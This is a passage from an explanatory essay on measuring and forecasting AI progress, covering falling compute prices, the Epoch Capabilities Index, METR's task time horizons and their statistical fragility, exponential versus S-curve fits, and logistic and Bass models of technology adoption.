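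Other estimates are similar or higher. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI had fallen 13-fold over the previous year. In early 2025, Ord assumed a fall of about fourfold a year, and so expected o3's thousandfold cost disadvantage on ARC-AGI to last about five years. At tenfold a year it would last three years, and at 13-fold a little over two and a half.

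These falling prices are compatible with Ord's steep cost curves, because Ord looks at the price of the newest results and Epoch AI looks at the price of older ones. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues note that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from more expensive models. Someone who always wants the best available answer may therefore pay more each year, while someone with an unchanging task pays much less. The measurements may also overstate how fast prices are falling, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

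Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, connects falling costs to the scaling laws. The compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of calculation, which better hardware and algorithms can deliver more cheaply. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year and algorithmic efficiency triples annually, a fixed budget buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year. That growth would halve the reducible loss in about five years at the Transformer's exponent, or the total loss in about nine years under the 2020 law. Continued scaling therefore depends on further efficiency gains, unless developers keep raising their budgets.

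### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Neither loss nor a single benchmark can track progress for long, because developers rarely publish comparable losses and benchmarks soon become too easy. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks and uses the results of models tested on several of them to estimate which are harder. Psychologists use the same approach, item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.

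Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. The statistical procedure estimates all three together from the scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

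The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.21 and 0.08. A model has to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. If the leading index score rises 14 points a year, that takes about one year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Rapid progress on a single benchmark may therefore mean only that its questions are similar in difficulty.

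Epoch AI calculates the index without using release dates or compute figures, so the index's steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption. However, the spacing of the scale depends on the formula. Each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by e^α, so ten points multiply the odds on ARC-AGI by about eight. A steady rise in the index therefore means an exponential rise in these odds.

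A single number also leaves out models' particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their formula explained on average 71% of the variation in scores. The hardest benchmarks are probably a little easier than the index implies, because few models have yet scored well enough on them to show their true difficulty.

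### From compute to index points

Ho and colleagues estimate from the Llama models that capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units. Their paper uses an older scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. These models score 130 and 150 on the current index, so one old unit is worth about 24 points, and ten times the compute adds about 9 points.

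Doubling compute therefore adds roughly 3 points. Since 2024 the leading score has risen about 6 points for each doubling of training compute, so about half of the gain came from other sources, such as better algorithms, better data and longer reasoning.

The table shows the same improvement on several scales. It combines Ho and colleagues' formulas with the index's, on the assumption that developers add compute without changing their methods.

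| Index score | Training compute | Expected ARC-AGI score | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 | 4% | 8 minutes |
| 140 | 12 | 25% | 38 minutes |
| 150 | 150 | 72% | 3 hours |
| 160 | 1,800 | 95% | 14 hours |

If the index rises steadily over time, the ARC-AGI score follows an S-curve and task length grows exponentially. The index grows logarithmically with compute, while task length follows a power law with an exponent of 3.69 × 0.168 ≈ 0.62, so ten times the compute multiplies task length by about 4.2. Returns still diminish, but far less than they do for loss, where the exponent is 0.05.

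The exponent is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 0.44 to 0.74 across Llama families. The last row of the table also extrapolates beyond the models that Ho and colleagues used to link capability with task length.

Raising a fixed number greater than 1 to the power of an index's score turns a steadily rising index into an exponential. The result means little unless the new scale is useful in its own right. Hours of work are a useful scale because people already plan and price projects in them.

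*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) measures progress with an index that rises when AI improves on an existing benchmark or when researchers introduce a new one. The index has doubled about every two and a half to three years, while papers and patents have doubled every ten. All three have grown exponentially, but more slowly than computing power, which doubled about every two years in their data, so output per unit of computing power has fallen. Douglas and Verstyuk account for the gap with a production function in which 1% more computing power raises output by only 0.2% and researchers' labour contributes the rest.

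### Which scale matters for economic value

Task length is a sensible starting point for estimating the value of AI to a company that wants to replace or speed up paid work. If workers earn a constant hourly wage, a task that takes twice as long is worth twice as much. If task length grows as training compute to the power of 0.62, the value of a task would rise more slowly than the compute needed to train the model. For value to keep pace with compute, value would have to grow as task length to the power of about 1.6 (1/0.62).

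Training AI to complete longer tasks could pay off even when each extra hour of task length costs more than the last, if long tasks are worth much more than the sum of short ones. A system that can finish a week-long project alone may save a manager from dividing up the work and checking every part. A developer can also recover the cost of training by selling the same model to millions of users.

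The length of task an AI system can complete also depends on how reliable it must be. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online debate about Ord's essays, gives the example of a system that completes 70-minute tasks half the time. If it is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, it will reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about one minute. Ord adds that the chance of failure seems to fall as a task goes on, and that one estimate of the 99% task length differs from METR's by a factor of 20. A doubling of the task length at 50% success may therefore be weak evidence of progress on work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

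In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its index. The index is a good way to rank models, but a high score doesn't mean a model can do a whole job.

Revenue seems to measure value more directly. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple each year, which would mean that revenue grows almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent close to 1. Ord doubts that the compute caused the revenue. He thinks it more likely that OpenAI bought as much compute as its revenue and investors allowed.

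OpenAI's annualised revenue has kept up its growth since then, rising from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Some of this growth came from finding new customers and charging them more, neither of which requires a better model. Revenue can also understate AI's benefits, because falling prices let users get more value than they pay for. Revenue shows that AI's commercial value has grown exponentially so far, but not how much further growth another tenfold increase in compute would bring.

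Forethought accepts that financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality. If they grew faster than compute, each extra dollar invested would earn more than the last, and a few companies would have reason to invest as much as they could.

### Linear progress from exponential resources

Altman's rule that intelligence is the logarithm of resources implies that AI improves at a constant rate as long as resources grow exponentially. Ord describes the same pattern more pessimistically, as steady gains that depend on inputs rising exponentially, which they can't do for ever. The index fits this pattern fairly well. Someone who expected each new model to bring a larger improvement than the last might mistake steady progress for a plateau.

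Ho and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much progress would slow if compute grew less quickly:

yearly gain in capability = 0.168 × ln(yearly growth of compute) + 0.297

The last number is the contribution of better algorithms and data. With fivefold growth in compute, the formula gives 0.57 units a year, close to the measured 0.55. The table shows the gain as a share of 0.57. In the last column, when compute growth slows, progress in algorithms and data slows in proportion, because researchers also need compute for their experiments.

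| Yearly growth of training compute | Speed if algorithms and data improve as before | Speed if they slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (recent trend) | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5-fold (same growth as new AI chip capacity) | 80% | 57% |
| 1.49-fold (fixed budget, better chips) | 64% | 25% |
| None | 52% | 0% |

The truth is probably somewhere between the two columns. Even if compute stopped growing, developers could still run different experiments on the chips they already had. If AI takes over more of the research, algorithms could improve faster.

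### How long training compute can keep growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. For AI models of all kinds, it estimates 4.4-fold yearly growth since 2010, mostly from higher spending rather than better chips. That makes the trend easier to interrupt than Moore's law, because a company can decide to stop raising its budget.

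Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as a soft limit on the length of a run. Extending a run from three months to a year gives four times the compute, which is less than one year of growth at the current rate. A developer who trains for much longer risks losing to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods.

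Data centre size is another constraint. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Once training runs can't get longer, fivefold growth a year would require developers to use a growing share of each site or spread a run across several sites.

Chip supply sets a more distant limit. If training runs grow fivefold a year while the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.6-fold, the largest run's share of that capacity nearly doubles each year. Starting from a 1% share, the largest run would need all the world's capacity after seven years, or in less than five if the share started at 5%. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, for all purposes, so a single run can hardly have used more than several per cent. Fivefold annual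 growth therefore probably has to end by the early 2030s unless chip production speeds up.

Money could run short sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and had reached almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Three more years of fourfold growth would take it to about $2.6 trillion a year. Cunningham and colleagues also name electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible constraints, but they don't predict when any of them will take effect.

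Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027, with compute contributing perhaps half as much to progress as it has since 2020. He argues that developers are running out of good text for pretraining and can expand reinforcement learning only about tenfold before it uses as much compute as pretraining. Beyond that point, they would have to expand both together, at much greater expense. He allows that a new way of using compute could keep progress going, as new chip technologies did for Moore's law. The evidence from 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown, but he did not predict one before 2027.

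## Testing which curve a series follows

Two groups of researchers fitted curves to much the same measurements of AI time horizons and reached conflicting forecasts. METR fitted an exponential and expected AI to manage many month-long software tasks within five years. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve and found that growth had passed its fastest point in June 2025. Both curves fitted the existing data closely, so the way to choose between them was to see which better predicted later measurements. So far, the exponential has predicted them much better.

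### A procedure for comparing curves

The same six steps work for chips, prices or AI scores:

1. Plot the series with an ordinary vertical axis and again with a logarithmic one. An exponential is straight only on the logarithmic axis, and an S-curve bends on both.
2. Fit several rival curves, including at least a straight line, an exponential and an S-curve.
3. Compare their errors on one scale, chosen beforehand. If the series grows many times over, errors in logarithms are usually best, because a 20% miss then counts the same for small and large values.
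4. Fit the curves again without the latest data and check how well each one predicts it.
5. Repeat the fit from different starting dates. If the growth rate changes a lot, one exponential does not describe the whole series.
6. Write down which future result would count against the fit before that result arrives.

Holding back data to test forecasts matters most, because a more flexible curve nearly always fits the past better. An exponential is the limit of an S-curve as its ceiling rises to infinity. The best S-curve therefore never fits worse than the best exponential when both minimise the same error, but it can still forecast much worse.

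The procedure also can't correct for a poor measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units as the Celsius scale does, where each degree is the same amount of warming. If so, even a curve that fits well describes progress only on the chosen scale.

### What past technologies show

Researchers can test forecasting rules by hindcasting. They take the data up to some past year, forecast the years that followed and compare the forecast with what happened. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules this way on the costs of 62 technologies. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production. Under Wright's law, cost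 falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output (the total number of units ever made) doubles.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. The reason is that output itself tended to grow exponentially. Write Wright's law as c = aX^(−w), where c is cost, X is cumulative output and w measures how fast cost falls. If X = X₀e^(gt), then

c = aX₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

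Cost therefore falls exponentially over time at the rate wg, as Moore's law predicts. For example, if each doubling of output cuts cost by 20%, w is 0.32. With output growing at 30% a year, cost falls at about 10% a year. Nobody could tell from the cost data which law applied.

The two laws give different predictions only when the growth rate of output changes. If it dropped to 15% a year, Wright's law would predict cost reductions of about 5% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%. Extending even a straight trend over time is therefore risky when investment in the technology is expected to slow.

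Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock of typical size K. Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- Future shocks add up, which contributes a variance of K²τ.
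- The estimated trend is itself off by an amount with variance K²/m. This error grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, so it contributes K²τ²/m.

The total variance is K²(τ + τ²/m). For a technology with yearly shocks of 10%, the table shows the typical factor by which this variance implies the forecast will be too high or too low.

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 20 yearly changes |
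|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.88 |

A short record hardly affects a forecast for next year but makes a long-range forecast much less accurate. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks that carry over into the following year, which makes forecast errors larger. With that adjustment, the rescaled hindcast errors for 53 technologies followed nearly the same distribution.

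These results support the exponential as a sensible starting assumption, with an error range that widens quickly. They are weaker evidence against S-curves, because none of the six rules Nagy and colleagues compared has a ceiling, and technologies that stalled early are less likely to have left long price records.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons are harder to interpret than prices because each one is a statistical estimate. The calculation has four steps:

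1. Professionals attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length, t.
2. An AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the system's success rate, p, to task length.
4. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms.

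The curve in the third step, as METR gives it, can be written as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

If t equals h, the system succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, h was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour. This makes β about 0.6. The fitted curve gives a success rate of 91% on 15-minute tasks and 82% on one-hour tasks. The decline is so gradual that a small change in the curve can move the 50% point by hours.

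AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for 12 hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so the system does not have an even chance of completing every 12-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

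Release dates enter only in the last step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that nothing in the estimation forces the horizons to grow exponentially. The straight line is an empirical result, and they don't dispute it.

### From seven months to less than four

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the method and found that the leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential explained 98% of the variation in the logarithms of those horizons. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that grows faster than any exponential), and both fitted much worse.

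In January 2026, METR revised its test, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the doubling times on the old and new sets of tasks.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

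The starting date affects the estimated growth rate more than the revision does. On the revised tasks, horizons grew 3.6-fold a year if the trend starts in 2019, but 17-fold a year if it starts in 2024. The revision barely changed the figure for the whole period because METR reused the old horizons for models from before 2023.

The revision also lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Part of the apparent acceleration after 2023 may therefore be due to a change in the test.

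METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. That rate is close to the recent ones in the January revision and nearly twice the original rate of one doubling every seven months. The paper's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

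### Holding back the latest result

METR's figures allow a simple version of the held-back-data test. On the revised tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5's was 214 minutes in August 2025. The table shows where a straight line and an exponential through those two points would be six months later, in February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

| | Horizon in February 2026 |
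|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.3 hours |
| Exponential (doubling every 148 days) | 8.4 hours |
| METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The straight line falls outside this interval, and the exponential falls well inside it. But the interval is too wide to distinguish a doubling time of 148 days from a considerably shorter one.

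Forecasts written in advance have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that very fast progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The actual horizon was little more than two hours, and the author concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

Five months later, Cotra made the opposite mistake. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 got halfway there within about a month, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

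### The case for an S-curve

Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the 15 leading models in METR's original data, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They don't state the unit, but the numbers are consistent with minutes squared, which would make typical errors about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

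The large difference is weak evidence about most of the record, because squared errors in minutes or hours depend mainly on the few longest horizons. If a curve misses every model's horizon by 20%, the error is about 1 minute for GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in the original data, and 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 173 minutes. After squaring, the newer model's error counts about a thousand times as much.

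METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms, where the two misses would count equally. The comparison therefore measures METR's curve by an error that METR never tried to minimise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

The S-curve fits the older models badly. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. The horizons on either side of that date were 94 minutes (o3, in April) and 109 minutes (Grok 4, in July), so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes. A rough reconstruction with that ceiling and inflection date puts GPT-4's horizon at less than half a minute, more than ten times too low. Yet this underestimate adds only about 2 to the mean squared error.

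Later models soon passed the ceiling. METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, two months before the date on the S-curve paper. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which was too wide to refute the curve on its own. Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the curve because the lower bound of its interval is above 300 minutes.

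Some caution is needed because METR tested Opus 4.6 on the revised tasks. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If it had raised the whole S-curve by as much, the ceiling would be about five hours, just below the bottom of the interval. However, METR again found exponential growth in its November update, which used longer tasks. A plateau that began in mid-2025 is no longer plausible.

### Several S-curves multiplied together

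Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which AI capability is the product of separate technologies that each follow an S-curve. Their theorem concerns k technologies with inflection points spaced evenly, α units of time apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the standard S-curve. If α is at least 2, the product goes through three phases:

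1. Until time 0, before any technology has reached its inflection point, it grows exponentially, roughly as e^(kx).
2. From then until the last inflection point, it follows exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²) approximately. It keeps growing, but by a shrinking percentage.
3. After the last inflection point, it levels off.

The percentage shrinks because the growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and each factor's growth rate, 1 − σ(x − iα), falls from 1 to 0 as the technology matures. With five technologies, the total growth rate starts at 5 and falls by about 1 each time a technology levels off. A long, nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis can therefore come before a plateau.

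The same calculation shows that the growth rate of a fixed set of S-curves multiplied together can never rise, because every term in the sum can only fall. But METR's doubling time has shortened since 2019. Unless the change in tasks explains all of that, new technologies must have added S-curves to the product.

The version that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data allows for this by multiplying the base model's capability by one plus a reasoning term, which is zero for models without reasoning training. In this fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

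METR's November results show no such plateau, although a few months is a short time to look for one. Ge and colleagues also say that another breakthrough could restart growth. Unless people agree in advance on what counts as a breakthrough, supporters of the model could explain almost any later result, by pointing to a new technology if growth continued or to the lack of one if it stopped.

METR rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no slowdown and because a ceiling fitted to early data is unreliable, but neither reason rules out a ceiling.

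### How much the horizons depend on the method

The horizons of the best models are much less certain than the trend. By March 2026, METR's test had few tasks that were hard for Opus 4.6 and none longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the upper end of the model's success curve. METR recalculated the model's 50% horizon under several reasonable alternatives.

| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
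|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

Counterintuitively, turning some of a model's failures into successes can lower its 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when a strong model occasionally fails one, the whole fitted curve becomes shallower and extends further into long tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The same change nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

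METR had made a related mistake itself. Until March 2026, its software included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of recent models. Removing the penalty lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

The human times are another weak point. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all tasks in the test had no usable human times. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Many of the tasks recorded as longest are probably shorter than recorded, which would exaggerate the horizons of the strongest models.

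Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether difficulty rises evenly with the time a task takes people. They allowed for a curved relation instead of assuming a straight line, and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method on all 12 measures they tried.

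This mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's general ability on the test without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the results nearly matched METR's published points. METR's straight line may therefore describe ability on its tasks better than it describes hours of human work.

### Why the doubling time is more reliable

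ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human data in November. METR counts only successful human attempts and treats the resulting task lengths as exact. The reanalysis included the failed attempts and the uncertainty in the times. Counting failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

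If every horizon h is too high by the same factor c, the whole line moves up by ln c, because ln(ch) = ln c + ln h. Its slope, which determines the doubling time, stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, who finished them faster than a typical professional would, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short. If the true length were proportional to the recorded length to the power of 1.2, the true horizons would grow 1.2 times as fast on a logarithmic axis, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true doubling time of 3 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

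Errors in both the level and the slope of the trend affect any date forecast from it. A 2.3-fold error in today's horizon moves the date by a little over four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by more than eight months if it is the original seven.

### Whether the trend carries over to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, features that most jobs lack. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on METR's benchmark with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of very rapid progress, gave horizons more than 100 times as long as those inside either company.

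A large gap is not surprising, because METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks and has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Naam's figures are useful because they measure the gap for work that AI companies want done.

But several features of the comparison could exaggerate the gap. For the benchmark side, Naam uses METR horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly. These estimates extend to models near or beyond the limit of METR's older test, which METR considered unreliable above 16 hours.

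The human times may not be comparable either. METR defines a task's length as the time a newly hired person or a freelancer would need. An employee who already knows the code might do the same work much faster. If a company bases task lengths on how long its experienced staff would take, its internal horizon will look shorter even when the AI performs equally well. Staff also choose which tasks to give an AI system, and may pick harder ones as it improves.

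If the gap were constant, real work would follow the benchmark trend after a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay would be 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or nearly three years at METR's original rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. If that continued, real work would follow a different curve, and adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast. Four months of data from one company is not enough to establish that the gap is growing.

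Other evidence also suggests that progress is uneven. Epoch AI tested several measures of AI progress for a recent acceleration and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. It found no clear acceleration on WeirdML, but had only about a year of earlier data. METR has seen similar exponential trends in some other fields, though at different levels. In video understanding, however, the time a task took people hardly predicted whether AI would succeed, so a time horizon would mean little there.

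METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which AI models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks and welcomed the attempt to measure them.

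Designing a good test is part of AI research, so these results are directly relevant to forecasts that AI will soon replace researchers. Using METR's exponential to predict when that will happen also requires assuming that judgement improves at a similar rate, for which there is much less evidence.

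## Estimating how long a capability takes to spread

AI time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year. Between November 2025 and early October 2026, the share of US businesses using AI rose only from 17.3% to 24.6%, according to the Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A better model reaches existing users as soon as its developer releases it, but each new user has to hear about it, decide that it is worth the cost and learn how to use it. Even a tenfold improvement may attract few new users if something other than the model's ability kept them away, such as a rule against putting patients' records into a chatbot.

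### The logistic and Bass curves

Economists usually describe adoption with a logistic curve. For this purpose it is convenient to write the formula in terms of t₀, the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling:

A(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by time t, L is the share who will ever adopt it, and k is again the growth rate at the start. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes ln 81/k, or about 4.4/k years. The time from any share a to a larger share b is

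(1/k) × [ln(b/(L − b)) − ln(a/(L − a))]

The same formula gives k if two surveys have measured a and b and one is willing to assume a ceiling.

The logistic curve can't explain the first users, because with none at the start it stays at zero for ever. Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, added them in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, then in his model

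dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The coefficient p is the yearly rate at which people buy regardless of what others do, for example after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient q measures how much that rate rises as other people buy. For a product launched at time zero, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t))/(1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Multiplying F by L gives the share of the whole population. In a 1990 review of earlier studies, Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann found average values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With these values, half the eventual buyers have bought after about 6.5 years. If p were half as large, perhaps because the seller hardly promoted the product, reaching half would take 8.4 years. Although q is usually called the coefficient of imitation, its fitted value also reflects falling prices and better versions, which attract buyers who are not imitating anyone.

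### Corn, electric motors and adoption lags

Zvi Griliches made the logistic curve a standard tool of economics in *Hybrid Corn* (1957). Hybrid seed gave higher yields, but breeders had to develop varieties suited to each region. For each US state, Griliches estimated when hybrids reached 10% of corn acreage, how fast their share then rose, and where it levelled off. In Iowa the share rose from about 10% to 90% in the four years after 1936, so the growth rate k was about 1 a year. Alabama reached 10% only in the late 1940s.

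Griliches attributed much of the variation to profit. Seed companies first entered the regions where they expected to sell the most, and farmers switched faster where hybrids added more to their income. Alabama started late largely because suitable seed wasn't available there earlier. Measuring the delay from the invention of hybrid corn would wrongly blame farmers for years when they couldn't buy suitable seed.

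Factory electrification took much longer. The first central power stations opened in 1882, but Paul David notes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899. Their share didn't pass 50% until around 1920. A logistic curve fitted to these two figures, with a ceiling of 100%, has a growth rate of about 0.14 a year and takes more than 30 years to go from 1% to 50%.

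Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which let owners use lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Owners had good reason to wait, since their old factories still worked and were expensive to replace. Electrification had little effect on manufacturing productivity growth until the 1920s.

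Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies. The lag measures how long a country takes to start using a technology, not how widely its people then use it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

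AI will probably spread faster at first than these averages suggest, because most people can use a chatbot on a phone or computer they already own. The history of electrification is more relevant to the later stage, when firms have to decide whether to reorganize their work around AI.

### Three ways to slow adoption

A dominant firm can delay the start of adoption by withholding a product, lower the rate by charging more for it, or lower the ceiling by refusing to serve some customers. The table compares these effects with a baseline in which k is 1 a year, as in Iowa, and everyone eventually adopts. Adoption starts at 1%.

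| Case | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Half the rate | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| Ceiling of 60% | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Two-year delay at the start | 4.4 | 6.6 |

The lower ceiling adds less than a month to the time needed to reach 10% adoption but more than a year to the time needed to reach 50%, and with a ceiling of 50% or less, adoption would never reach 50%. Adoption reaches 10% after 4.4 years with the delay and 4.8 years with the slower rate, so the two look similar at that point, although the slower rate eventually holds adoption back far more. Telling them apart requires several measurements after adoption has begun, because a delay shifts the curve without changing its slope.

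Two years is a long time in AI. Time horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would grow about 100-fold in two years. People who start using a capability two years late miss two years of benefits, but they don't stay two years behind because they start with the better version.

### From access to reorganised work

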